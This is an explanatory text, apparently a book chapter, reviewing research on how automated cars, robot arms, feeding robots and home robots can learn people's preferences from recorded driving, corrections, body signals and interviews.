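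The experiment depended on participants not recognising their own driving. Some recognised it in a pilot because the simulator's touchy steering and stiff brakes had left distinctive jerks in the recordings. The researchers adjusted the controls and smoothed out some of the side-to-side movement on the expressway, but kept the distances between cars the same. They also changed the scenery and the surrounding cars, shuffled the order and never used the phrase "driving style". In each task, participants rode in all four styles and then rated each one for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

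To compare driving styles objectively, Basu and colleagues combined measurements such as following distance, braking distance and turning speed into a defensiveness score. Thirteen of the 15 participants scored between the aggressive car and the defensive one, so most could choose a car that drove either more aggressively or more defensively than they did.

On average, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own. On each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own driving, but between 46% and 67% misidentified which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs, which in turn had a correlation of only 0.40 with the defensiveness of their actual driving. One participant, riding in a copy of their own lane change, complained that "we gave a lot of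 room, more than I would have probably".

Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But people may instead enjoy a ride and then assume they drive that way themselves. Both ratings came from the same interview, so the correlation fits either explanation. If people start from a picture of their own driving, a car could ask them to describe it and follow the description. But if they assume they drive in whatever way they enjoy, their description adds no information beyond their reaction to the ride.

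The preference for defensive driving was also less uniform than the average suggests. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and the other six never did. Someone choosing at random among four styles would pick their own on all four tasks only once in 256 attempts, on average. Ties may explain part of this, since participants could give several styles the top rating, but some people evidently liked their own driving even when it was disguised. The main statistical test also treated repeated answers from the same 15 people as independent, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

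The difference between participants' own driving style and the style they preferred was statistically significant in two tasks, changing lanes with another car coming up fast and stopping at a light before turning left. In a simpler lane change, the average difference was in the opposite direction. Several participants had driven more defensively than the defensive car but still preferred that car to one that copied their own driving.

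### More recordings of the wrong thing

The driver in the invented example follows at 1.5 seconds on average. Suppose as a passenger she would like the car to average 2.5 seconds. That requires a weight of +0.83, whereas the program learned a weight of −0.83 from her driving.

More recordings would not reveal the error. If her average gap varies from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.13 seconds after ten trips and 0.013 seconds after a thousand, but it is still a full second away from the gap she wants. Testing the model on new recordings of her driving would not reveal the error either, because the model would predict them well.

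A person's driving could still be useful if the program could account for how it differed from what she wanted as a passenger. Basu and colleagues suggest trying to learn this difference. Copying the driver and adding a safety margin would probably not be enough, since in the lane change people preferred less room than they had left when driving. The correction would have to depend on the situation, and finding it would require collecting passengers' reactions.

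Of the five reasons why rules fail, this mainly illustrates people being wrong about themselves. Nearly every participant might have endorsed the explicit rule "drive like me", but about half of them could not pick out the behaviour it described. Their preference for one ride over another may well have been tacit, but a recording of their driving did not contain it.

### Better simulators and more choice

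The sample was narrow, with 15 students, 12 of them aged 18 to 24. They sat at a table in front of a classroom projection screen, using a gaming wheel and pedals, and could not feel the car brake or accelerate. People may also drive more boldly in a simulator because nobody can get hurt. If so, the recordings exaggerated how aggressively the participants normally drive, and some of their apparent preference for caution was a preference for their everyday style. Participants also had only four styles to choose from, which may not have included the one they wanted.

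Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a much more realistic simulator, with a complete car cabin on a moving platform. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 steered along a rural road with more than 30 curves, thinking they were only getting to know the route, while the researchers secretly recorded their steering. The participants then rode along the same road in four driving styles, in dry weather and in rain. One style replayed their own steering. The other three used settings from an earlier study of real driving: a passive style, a sporty style that cut corners, and one that aimed for the middle of the lane.

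| Style | Relaxation (out of 10) | Comfort (out of 10) | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.62 | 8.40 | 8.34 | 3.95 |
| Middle of the lane | 7.79 | 7.92 | 7.94 | 3.89 |
| Replay of own steering | 7.05 | 7.06 | 6.96 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.60 | 5.80 | 5.73 | 3.04 |

Only 18% clearly recognised the replay as their own driving. The result agrees with that of Basu and colleagues, although it concerns only steering, because the simulator controlled the speed even while participants drove. Another possible explanation for the replay's low ratings is that participants disliked their imperfect execution more than their style. The replay reproduced their steering in an unfamiliar machine, including the wobbles, while the controllers behind the other styles steered more evenly. That would explain why even the middle-of-the-lane style, which was not especially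 cautious, scored higher than the replay.

The passive style also moved about 22 centimetres away from oncoming trucks, while the sporty and middle-of-the-lane styles reacted little or not at all. At set points during each ride, participants rated how relaxed they felt. When a truck approached, their ratings fell from 0.95 to 0.66 in the replay and from 0.45 to 0.10 in the sporty style, but barely changed in the passive one (1.34 to 1.31). When Haselberger and colleagues asked afterwards about the reaction to oncoming traffic, only 15% of participants had noticed clear differences and 20% had noticed none. This comes close to a tacit preference in the strict sense, because people responded to something that few of them could have asked for. The passive style differed in other ways too, so the small sideways movement may not be the only reason its ratings held steady.

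Rain also reduced relaxation in the sporty style, from 0.50 to 0.06. Ratings of the replay rose slightly, from 0.72 to 0.90. The rise could be chance, but the researchers suggest that people had steered more carefully on the wet road and liked the result when it was replayed. A car that copied its driver would therefore need to account for the weather in which the driving was recorded.

In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) dealt with the shortage of options by letting people adjust the car themselves. Fourteen participants drove on a simulated highway in a motion simulator, then rode as passengers and used a touchscreen to change how the car accelerated, overtook and followed other cars. They chose rides that were slower and smoother than their own driving, stayed closer to the middle of the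 lane and left longer gaps.

Some of this difference probably comes from the automated controller, which may drive more smoothly and stay better centred than a person at almost any setting. The lower speeds and longer gaps are therefore better evidence of preference than the smoothness and centring. Shah and colleagues also report that preferences often ran opposite to people's own driving, based on a similarity measure that was mostly negative. That measure can turn negative when everybody shifts in the same direction, so it does not necessarily mean that the boldest drivers wanted their cars to drive the most cautiously.

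### The case for copying the driver

Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016), however, found in *Should my car drive as I do?* that most drivers preferred an automated car to use their own style or a similar one. They recorded drivers overtaking in three highway situations in the German Aerospace Center's motion simulator, sorted the manoeuvres in each situation into four styles, and had the drivers return to ride in an automated car. Some chose a different style, and all of them disliked small safety margins and hard acceleration.

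In *Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?*, Käthner (2017) described a very similar procedure, in which people overtook 25 times in each situation and came back three months later. A conference abstract with the same title gives results for 35 drivers, who compared their own style with four typical ones. Many liked their own style, though not in every situation, and the great majority liked certain typical styles. These reports come from the same institute and may share participants, so they should not count as independent confirmation of one another.

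In *Exploring Personalised Autonomous Vehicles to Influence User Trust*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) built a prototype that identified its user's driving style and adapted to it. Their 36 participants reported more trust and comfort with this car than with one that did not adapt.

Reviews of the field find the same disagreement. *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust* (2023) reports that studies disagree on whether drivers trust cars that match their driving style. Haselberger and colleagues list four studies in which people preferred their own style, two in which they did not, and others in which the preference depended on age.

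The studies disagree partly because they offered different alternatives to a copy of the driver's own style. Sun and colleagues compared a personalised car with a standard one, so participants could prefer the personalised car even if they would have liked another style more. Basu and colleagues and Haselberger and colleagues offered a deliberately cautious style, and it did better than the copy. Griesche and colleagues counted a preference for a similar style as support for copying, though a similar style could be somewhat calmer than the driver's own. They also found that everybody disliked small margins and hard acceleration, so anybody who overtook like that would have disliked a faithful copy.

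The evidence is therefore stronger for a general dislike of aggressive driving than for a preference for one's own style or a more defensive one. Bold drivers are less likely than careful drivers to be happy with a car that drives as they do. A plausible reason comes from research cited by Haselberger and colleagues, which shows that people prefer lower speeds when somebody else has control and find the same movements more demanding in an automated car than when they drive.

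This preference might not last. Most participants in these experiments had little or no experience of riding in an automated car, and Haselberger and colleagues note that people may accept bolder driving as they come to trust the technology. If so, the preference for a very cautious car is partly constructed during the first few rides, and a car that learned it in the first week would be too cautious a year later. None of these experiments followed passengers for long enough to test this.

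### New systems with the old assumption

Developers have kept building cars that copy their drivers. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes a driving function that learns from drivers taking over control. It notes that earlier work on personalised cruise control usually measured how well a model copied recorded driving, not whether the driver was satisfied.

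In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 people driving four simulated routes of about a kilometre, two of them eight times each. They described each driver's style using the ten measurements that varied most between people across the 55 hours of driving. They then trained a small network to calculate these ten numbers from a planned path, and adjusted the last stage of a self-driving model until its paths produced numbers close to the driver's. In a comparison of several ways to learn a style, their method scored 0.706 for similarity to the driver and inverse reinforcement learning scored 0.659.

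In the main test, personalisation raised the average similarity between the car's driving and its driver's from 0.665 to 0.680. Repeated drives by the same person scored 0.941, and drives by different people scored 0.681. If these scores are directly comparable, the personalised car drove about as much like its driver as another person did.

Dong and colleagues also asked 50 people to compare the personalised car with the original model, and 76% preferred the personalised car on one route and 72% on the other. This is their best evidence that copying pleases people, but personalisation also raised the model's general driving score from 58 to 70 on the same data, so participants may simply have preferred a car that drove better. Dong and colleagues did not offer them a calmer car that drove equally well, a comparison that was needed given the results of the earlier experiments.

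Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, also assume that people expect an automated car to drive much as they do. Their system learns from people who deliberately drove in many styles, and arranges the driving on a scale from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive). To build the scale, they used the pairwise formula from the first section, but asked which of two actions is more aggressive. A written rule supplied the answers, giving higher scores for speed, heavy throttle, closeness to other cars and moving out of lane near them. The user chooses a position on the scale with a slider.

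The slider makes the system less dependent on its starting assumption, because a fast driver can choose a slow car. Liu and colleagues tested whether the car followed the setting and how safely it drove, but not which settings people liked or whether these matched their own driving. They acknowledge that the same setting can feel different from place to place, for example by producing full acceleration from a standstill but a slow turn at a junction. Drivers might therefore have to keep moving the slider, as the differences between tasks in Basu and colleagues' experiment also suggest. Drivers can also make such adjustments in words. *Drive My Way* (2026) combines a driver's long-term habits with spoken-style instructions about what the driver wants at that moment.

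Recorded driving can also serve as a first guess at the style a passenger wants. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that adjusts a car's driving style each time a passenger compares rides. Without a first guess, the program would have to try many styles, some of them unpleasant for the passenger. It therefore uses a simulated judge, built from real human driving data, to steer the search towards styles the passenger is likely to tolerate. In simulation, this method found a good style faster and with fewer bad rides, and the passenger's comparisons still determined the final choice.

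## Learning from takeovers and body movements while the robot works

When a driver presses the accelerator while the car is controlling its own speed, she reveals a reaction to the car's driving that recordings of her own driving don't capture. Because she is reacting to the car's driving, it matters less that many people misjudge how they drive. This evidence also comes from ordinary use, without a special session for comparing rides.

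A correction contains less information than a demonstration in one respect. A person giving a demonstration chooses every action, and inverse reinforcement learning assumes that her actions come close to what she wants. A person making a correction starts from what the machine has already chosen. If the car is slowing to 80 km/h and the driver takes it up to 94, she has shown that she prefers 94 to 80 at that spot, but she may have wanted 87 and overshot. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, therefore treat a correction as a comparison in which the corrected movement has a higher value than the planned one but need not be the best possible.

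The timing of a correction is also evidence. If the driver did nothing for ten minutes and then pressed the pedal, the car can count most of that time as acceptable and the last moments before the press as unacceptable, since people take time to react. But inaction is weak evidence of approval, because she may have been looking out of the window or unwilling to make the effort. A car that always brakes gently also gets no evidence of how she would react to hard braking.

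### From pedal presses to a speed profile

In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager and colleagues (2026) taught a driving assistant to learn from such interventions. The assistant controls speed but not steering, and uses a map to plan a target speed for every point on the route, called a speed profile. It slows down early enough to reach a lower speed limit exactly at the sign, speeds up only after passing the sign for a higher one, and chooses its speed in bends based on their curvature.

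The driver can override this plan. If she presses the accelerator, the assistant takes over again when she lets go. If she brakes, it switches off until she reactivates it. She can also use a lever to change the set speed, for example by adding 5 km/h, and the change lasts until the next speed limit. The standard version doesn't store any of these overrides for the next trip.

In earlier recordings on real roads, drivers mostly intervened to adjust the speed to their taste, not because of traffic. They did so consistently in particular places but not in similar places elsewhere. For example, someone might speed up in a few bends on the way to work but not in others. Schwager and colleagues therefore made the assistant learn a speed for each place instead of a general driving style. This avoids having to list the features that distinguish one bend from another, but the assistant can't apply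 what it learns on one road to another.

Replaying a driver's recorded speed can reproduce driving that the driver did not want. In one of the real recordings, the driver pressed the accelerator four times as the assistant slowed for two successive lower speed limits, and the car began slowing again after each press. A replay would have reproduced these four surges, but the driver later explained that a later and smoother deceleration would have been better.

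The algorithm therefore processes the recording before learning from it. In an invented example, the limit drops from 100 to 80 km/h at a sign 140 metres along the road. The assistant plans to slow steadily, from 92 km/h at 80 metres to 88 at 100 metres and 80 at the sign. At 100 metres the driver presses the accelerator, reaching 92 km/h at 120 metres and 94 at 140 metres, where she releases the pedal.

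The algorithm begins by stretching the intervention backwards, because she was probably dissatisfied before her foot moved. Each recorded position d moves to a new position d′:

d′ = d − 0.5 × (140 − d)

The start moves from 100 metres to 80, the point at 120 metres moves to 110, and the end stays at 140. The start can move back by no more than the distance the car covers in three seconds, so that a long press does not overwrite too much of the plan. Here that distance would be about 73 metres, so the 20-metre shift is within the limit. For safety, the algorithm stretches the recording less near sharp bends.

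The stretched recording now begins at 88 km/h, but the car was actually doing 92 at the 80-metre mark. To remove this jump, the algorithm adds the missing 4 km/h at the start and reduces the addition steadily to zero at the end:

v′ = v + 4 × (1 − (d′ − 80) / 60)

This adds 2 km/h at the halfway point, 110 metres along. The algorithm then averages the result with the original plan, on the assumption that people overreact when they correct a machine.

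| Position | Original plan | Stretched recording | Jump removed | Average with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 92 km/h | 88 km/h | 92 km/h | 92 km/h |
| 110 m | 86 km/h | 92 km/h | 94 km/h | 90 km/h |
| 140 m | 80 km/h | 94 km/h | 94 km/h | 87 km/h |

The averaging continues past the sign until the car returns to its original speed. A filter then smooths the profile, and the result becomes the plan for the next trip.

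If the driver is happy to pass the sign at 87 km/h, she leaves the pedal alone and the plan stays as it is. If she accelerates to 94 again, the plan for that point rises to 90.5, and if she does so on another trip, it rises to 92.25. Averaging lets the assistant distinguish an overreaction from a real wish for 94, but she has to repeat the correction. The algorithm copies changes to the set speed in full instead of averaging them, and if she makes one shortly after a new limit begins, it applies the change to the whole section of road with that limit.

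### What the drivers reported

The 43 participants came from various departments of one company and regularly used driver assistance. They drove a winding 4.5-kilometre country road in a simulator on a moving platform, and each drive took about three and a half minutes. After two practice drives, they drove three times with the standard assistant, intervening as they liked on the first two drives and not at all on the last. They then did the same with the learning version, which started from their interventions on the second standard drive and updated its plan after each new one.

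| Measure | Standard assistant | Learning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds (out of 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time under any intervention | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Time under pedal interventions | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Time under set-speed interventions | 39.76% | 12.42% |

The counting method makes the drop in set-speed interventions look larger. With the standard assistant, a change counted for as long as it was active, whereas with the learning assistant, a change carried over from an earlier drive no longer counted. A driver who always wanted 5 km/h more would therefore be recorded as intervening a great deal in the first half of the study and not at all in the second, even though the car drove at the same speeds. Drivers do benefit from not having to enter the setting again, but the pedal figure, which fell by almost half,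 is a better measure of how often the car's speed displeased them.

Everyone drove the standard version first, because the learning version needed their interventions. They had driven the road five times before they tried the learning version, so they may have intervened less because they knew the road or were tired of intervening. The researchers had also told them that the assistants adapted to their preferences in some way, which could have raised their expectations. A comparison group that used the standard version in both halves would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the speed ratings, in which 40 people favoured the learning version and only three favoured the standard one.

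The assistant also learned from accidental presses, because the study did not filter them out. Affected drivers found it difficult and irritating to undo this learning. The averaging step probably made this worse. If an accident adds 7 km/h to the plan, one perfect correction still leaves 3.5 km/h, and a second leaves 1.75. Schwager and colleagues suggest classifying interventions by their cause and learning only from those that a driver repeats over several trips. This would also make genuine preferences slower to learn.

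The most common complaint was that the car gave no explanation for its speed. When the display showed a legal limit and a set speed of 70 km/h, the car might drive faster or slower because of how the driver had used the pedals on an earlier trip. Participants wanted an icon or a short text to explain this. Six of them gave the learning version a lower general rating than the standard one. Several participants said the lack of communication was their main reason for preferring the standard version overall, even though they liked the learned speeds better. The researchers learned that people wanted an explanation only by asking for comments, since pedal presses don't show this.

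### Rules that a driver should not be able to train away

In the example above, the new plan takes the car past an 80 km/h sign at 87 km/h. The standard assistant exceeds the limit only when the driver presses the accelerator, which she has to do every time. Once the car has learned from her, a single press on Monday makes it speed on Tuesday without anyone deciding that it should, perhaps with another family member driving.

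The simplest safeguard would be to cap the learned speed at the legal limit. In the example, the car would then have to slow from 90 to 80 km/h over the last 30 metres, braking harder than in the original plan. The driver wanted to brake later and more smoothly, but the original plan already reached the limit exactly at the sign, so braking later within the law would have meant braking harder. A designer who adds the cap therefore has to accept that some drivers will keep pressing the accelerator.

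The case for the cap is that a speed limit also protects people outside the car. The driver's presses are evidence of what she wants, but not of what a pedestrian or an oncoming driver would accept. The same reasoning applies to the highest safe speed in a bend and to the distance from a cyclist. A learned preference could make the car more cautious than these limits require, but not less. Within the limits, it could determine how early the car slows or how strongly it accelerates. If a manufacturer does allow speeding, requiring the driver to set it explicitly on every trip would at least leave the decision to her.

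### Pushing a robot arm

Robot arms used to treat a person's push as a disturbance. They gave way, then returned to their planned path as soon as the person let go, so anyone who disliked the path had to keep pushing. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treated the push as evidence about the person's reward function instead:

θ ← θ + α × [Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)]

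As in the rule that learns from recorded driving, θ contains the weights and α sets the size of the step. Φ adds up each feature along a path, and the rule now compares the path the person pushed the arm towards with the path the arm was about to take. The arm updates its weights during the task and replans the rest of the movement.

Suppose the arm is carrying a mug of coffee, and the robot gives a weight of 0.2 to staying close to the table and 0.8 to keeping the mug upright. Someone pushes the arm down, which raises closeness by 0.4 but accidentally tilts the mug and lowers uprightness by 0.1. If α is 0.5, the weight on closeness rises to 0.4, as the person intended, but the weight on uprightness falls to 0.75. After a few more such pushes, the robot would do too little to avoid spilling. Losey and colleagues dealt with this by assuming each push is meant to correct a single feature. In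 the simplified version that runs in real time, the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, so the weight on uprightness stays at 0.8. Someone who wants to correct two features therefore has to do so at different times.

When a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table edge, takes a longer path and changes posture. The largest of these changes may not be the one the person cares about. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes letting people correct the scene instead. A virtual robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the objects until the movement becomes acceptable. Since the robot's motion stays fixed, only the object that moved can explain the correction. In one test, a cup stood next to a laptop and only the laptop mattered. One model learned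 this from edits to the scene, but none learned it from movements of the arm. The researchers produced all the corrections themselves, so it is unknown how easily other people would use the method.

Words can also resolve the ambiguity, provided the person can name what bothers her. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combined physical corrections with spoken comments. A driver who steers away from roadworks might want to avoid the cones or simply to change lanes, and "Stay far from the cones!" settles the matter. A large language model works out which features the comment concerns, how their weights should change and how certain this interpretation is. In a simple case, a relevant feature's weight then changes by:

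[s / (s + 1)] × (change from the push) + [1 / (s + 1)] × (change from the words)

The number s is small when the language model is confident. With s = 0.1, the words count for 91% and the push for 9%. With s = 10, after a vague comment such as "Stay away!", the shares reverse. Features the comment does not concern hardly change.

Fifteen people without special training tried the method with a steering wheel in a driving simulator. They ranked it above learning from steering alone or from words alone, and it recovered the intended weights more accurately. However, the researchers had first shown them the behaviour to teach. The study therefore tested how well people could convey a preference they had been given, which is easier than conveying a tacit one of their own.

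*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) examined what robots could learn from when people intervene. In the study, 120 people watched a robot arm put shapes into coloured holes. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at the wrong hole. When someone took hold of it, the timing helped a program work out which spot they were aiming for before they had finished moving the arm. Once they had let go, the timing added nothing, because people usually released the arm very close to the goal. The timing also did not help when the analysis included interventions in the last tenth of the movement.

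Wang and Fitzgerald took 876 of these corrections and also used the seconds before each one. They assumed that the person's opinion of the movement gets steadily worse until she intervenes, so each moment counts as better than the next. A program trained on these comparisons could predict the time until an intervention, and its average error was about a second. Comparisons between the corrected and planned movements were particularly useful for identifying the goal.

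These predictions worked about as well for people whose corrections the program had never seen. That is encouraging, but the task had a correct answer that everyone shared, so we can learn little about personal taste from this result. When people intervene also depends on what they think of the robot. In earlier work with the same participants, Wang and colleagues found that people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. An early push may therefore reflect high expectations more than a strong dislike of the movement.

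### Signals that nobody means as instructions

Pressing a pedal or pushing an arm is deliberate, whereas people chew without intending to instruct a robot. Gupta and colleagues use the term "implicit control" for robots that act on their own but adjust to natural behaviour such as chewing. They analysed participants' comments on two feeding robots, WAFFLE and CRAFTT, which different teams developed independently.

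*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) holds back the next bite until the diner seems ready. The diner wears glasses with a motion sensor and a throat microphone that picks up swallowing and speech but not room noise. A small neural network uses each second of these signals to estimate how long it will be until the diner's next bite. The robot moves the food towards the mouth while the estimate is at or below a threshold, and stops while it is above. For example, an estimate of five seconds makes the robot advance if the threshold is six seconds, but wait if it is four. The diner can choose how assertive the robot should be on a scale from 1 to 5.

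To train the network, the researchers recorded 14 people eating with a robot. Six moved the robot towards their mouths by holding down a button. For the other eight, a researcher secretly held the button, following written guidelines about the cues that caregivers use. The network therefore learned its timing partly from the diners and partly from explicit rules that a person applied with judgement.

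Its estimates were off by 2.83 seconds on average, only slightly better than the 3.25 seconds from always guessing the average. The robot can still work well because it continuously revises its estimate and diners find many timings acceptable.

Fifteen people without motor impairments compared WAFFLE with a robot that waited for them to open their mouths and with one that brought a bite every 45 seconds. They sat in a wheelchair with straps that restricted their movement. When they ate alone, 13 judged WAFFLE's timing exactly right, nine said the same of the mouth-opening robot, and none did of the fixed-interval robot. During a conversation, eight judged WAFFLE's timing exactly right, eight said the same of the fixed-interval robot, and five did of the mouth-opening robot. Overall, 13 ranked WAFFLE first.

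Everyone who ate alone found the fixed interval too slow, so a shorter one would have been a fairer test. WAFFLE's advantage in timing over the timer disappeared during conversation, where the developers had expected natural cues to be especially useful. One participant complained that WAFFLE was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk". Even so, participants felt more in control with WAFFLE than with the timer, and two thirds of them ranked it first for social meals.

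Two people with motor impairments also used WAFFLE at home, with a different robot arm. One chose the most cautious setting and the other the most assertive, and both were happy with the result. The woman who chose the assertive setting said she often had to tell caregivers to watch whether she was still chewing. She could evidently put this part of her preference into words, but with the sensors she didn't have to repeat it at every meal.

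For these two diners, the researchers had added a fixed rule that the robot would complete its approach once it was within five centimetres of the mouth. In the earlier study, people had opened their mouths as the food approached, and this had triggered false stop signals from the sensors.

CRAFTT adjusts how the robot delivers the food. A camera that also measures depth records the diner's small facial expressions, head movements and gaze direction. The program compares them with the diner's usual behaviour and treats the differences as signs of comfort or stress. It then changes how fast the arm approaches and how far from the mouth it stops, balancing comfort against speed and the physical effort of reaching the food.

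Twenty-six people without impairments tried CRAFTT and a version that did not adapt, without knowing which was which. They liked CRAFTT for opposite reasons. One was pleased that it moved faster and another that it moved slower. It also came closer to one diner and stopped further away from another, so no fixed speed or distance would have suited them all.

Many participants could not explain why they preferred the adaptive robot, and one called it a "gut feeling". Their preference is much closer to being tacit in the strict sense than the driver's wish for smoother deceleration. But the robot has to treat a change of expression as a response to its own movement. If a diner frowns at the taste of the food or at something a friend has said, the robot could slow down unnecessarily.

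Most of the relevant comments on both systems linked a sense of control to the robot's responsiveness (11 of 15 for WAFFLE and 13 of 15 for CRAFTT). Participants often felt they could influence the robot even when they did not know how. The counts are a rough guide because one person classified the comments for each system and some of the analysts had helped to develop the robots.

Other participants wanted a clear command. One liked a robot that waited for them to open their mouth for each bite because it "relied on an explicit cue". Another disliked having to think of something to do whenever they wanted WAFFLE to wait, and some felt they had to sit "unnaturally still" before it would feed them. They had started deliberately trying to control the robot with their heads, without instructions or any guarantee that it would work. Some CRAFTT participants preferred the non-adaptive version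 because it was more consistent.

Gupta and colleagues recommend implicit control for small decisions that people would otherwise have to make repeatedly, and for close contact in which comfort matters. People should also be able to understand easily which behaviour leads to which response. They suggest designers can combine implicit control with explicit commands, such as a safety override. A diner who cannot easily turn away from an approaching fork could then reliably stop it, even if the sensors misread her expression.

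## Interviewing people about what a home robot should do

Corrections and body movements can teach a robot only about things it has already started doing. That is acceptable when a car slows down too early, but not when a home robot lights a stove its owner didn't want it to use. An interview can take place before the robot acts. It also lets people mention circumstances that their reactions would not reveal, such as a fear of fire or a cramped wardrobe. However, a direct question like "What do you prefer?" usually gets a general opinion, which leaves out much the same things as written rules do.

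### Going back to one moment

Pierre Vermersch developed the explicitation interview, which guides a person back into one concrete experience. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) describe the method in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*. The interviewee picks one occasion with a definite time and place, and the interviewer helps her recall it by asking what she saw, heard and felt as it began. If she gazes into space and speaks more slowly, she is probably remembering the moment instead of theorising about it. The interviewer then asks what happened next and how she did it, without suggesting any answers. The interviewer never asks why, because that invites justifications. If she starts describing what she usually does, the interviewer steers her back to the chosen occasion.

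In this invented exchange, two interviewers question the owner whose robot set the sofa cushions in a row, and who could not say what was wrong with them. The first asks what she prefers, and she says she likes a room to be tidy but homely, which the robot cannot act on. The second asks her to go back to yesterday evening, as she walks into the room, and say what she sees. "The sofa," she says. "I don't sit down. I'm standing there with my tea." The interviewer asks what she is looking at while she stands there. "The cushion at the lamp end," she says. "It's upright." The interviewer then asks what she does next, and she says, "I put the tea down, push the cushion flat against the arm and lean on it to read."

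The second interviewer never mentioned reading or the lamp, but the robot can now use the owner's answer that one cushion belongs flat against the arm at the lamp end. This was an unstated preference, since she described it easily once she was thinking about the right moment. She still cannot say why the room looks impersonal. More questions might help her explain that too, or she might start making up reasons.

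### Asking about robots that people have only seen on video

Few people have lived with a robot, so researchers at the University of Hertfordshire used videos to give them something to recall. In *Video Prototyping in Human-Robot Interaction*, Syrdal, Otero and Dautenhahn (2008) showed each of 15 people one of three films and then held explicitation interviews. In one film, a robot inspects some bottles while its owner is out of the room. Two of the five viewers thought this was polite because the robot was learning without disturbing her. But most of the discussion was about trust, privacy and what else a robot might examine when left alone, such as a bowl of spaghetti. The researchers concluded that the interviews had taught them more about broad motives and attitudes than about details of the interaction. They used the results to write questionnaires, and recommended the method for the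 early stages of design.

In *Exploring Human Mental Models of Robots through Explicitation Interviews*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2010) later studied fewer people in more depth. They picked three interviews from a larger set because the participants' backgrounds contrasted. All three participants had watched a robot the size of a medium dog help its owner, Anne, serve tea to a guest. Some of the robot's behaviour was based on that of dogs, which the interviewer deliberately did not mention. At one point the robot drove slowly into the guest's foot to make him look up from his newspaper.

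A man with dogs at home found the bump quite acceptable, but thought the robot was pointless because Anne could have carried everything herself. A doctoral student in computer science thought the robot had no other way to get attention, since it could not make a noise. The third participant, a woman with severe arthritis, would have preferred a beep, but withdrew the objection because the guest had not seemed to mind. Designers should be cautious about her change of mind, since she might well have minded if the robot had driven into her own foot.

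She also noticed that Anne had to bend too far to load the robot, and said she would want it to stop a little further away. A reward function can easily weigh distance, but a designer might have set it only to avoid collisions. She could imagine using the robot because she remembered breaking her leg and having to wait for her family to make her a cup of tea. The study was about how people come to understand a robot, so these preferences came up in passing, and three hand-picked people cannot show how common they are.

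In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) interviewed four older adults twice. In the first round, about daily routines, participants described forgetting which drawer held what, missing their medication and struggling to carry things. In the second, the researchers showed them short videos of robotic furniture, including a cabinet with motorised drawers and a cart that drives to set places in the home, and explained what each function was for. They then asked how the furniture should behave in situations such as looking for a lost item or coming home with heavy shopping.

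People now talked less about what the furniture could do than about when it should act and how it should ask. They wanted it to check with them before closing a drawer or moving. All four wanted the cart to approach by itself when their hands were full. One also liked the idea of sitting on it to put on shoes, but wanted it to come as a chair only when asked. The same person asked for adjustable drawer speeds to avoid being startled.

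Some of the questions took the form "Would this help?", which encourages people to say yes, so their general approval is weak evidence. The conditions they attached are more informative. But none of the four had lived with the furniture, and someone who wants to confirm every drawer movement may tire of doing so after a week. Their wish for confirmation could therefore be partly a constructed preference, formed while they watched an unfamiliar machine.

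### Five people and 173 household tasks

Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, covered far more of the household. They wanted to know which tasks people would hand over to a robot and which they would keep. In long interviews, they presented five adults aged 65 to 85 with a series of scenarios. In one, the person has asked for help with a meal and the robot is about to pour oil into a pan on the stove.

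For each scenario, the researchers asked how the robot should respond, why, whether the answer would change under certain conditions, and in what other situations the robot should do the same. The question about conditions brings out exceptions that people would not think to mention. Participants could skip tasks or add their own. Each discussed 74 to 85 tasks, and together they covered 173. The researchers sorted the answers into four types: do it now, do it later, remind me to do it, and leave it alone.

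The answers often depended on circumstances. One participant wanted the robot to water the plants, but to remind them at weekends instead, when they had time to enjoy the job. Another was happy for it to put away pots and pans, except while people were asleep. Someone else didn't mind it folding laundry but didn't want it moving around nearby in a tight closet. Opinions on mixing cake batter ranged from trusting the robot to follow a recipe to "I'd rather do it myself".

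Patel and Chernova measured how far people agreed using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of tasks on which two people gave the same answer, and p_e is the share on which they would have matched by chance. In an invented example, two people each want the robot to do 60 out of 100 tasks and leave the other 40 alone. If their choices were unrelated, they would still agree on about 52 tasks (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). If they actually agree on 63, kappa is (0.63 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.23. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The average across pairs of participants in the study was also 0.23, so one person's answers are a poor guide to another's.

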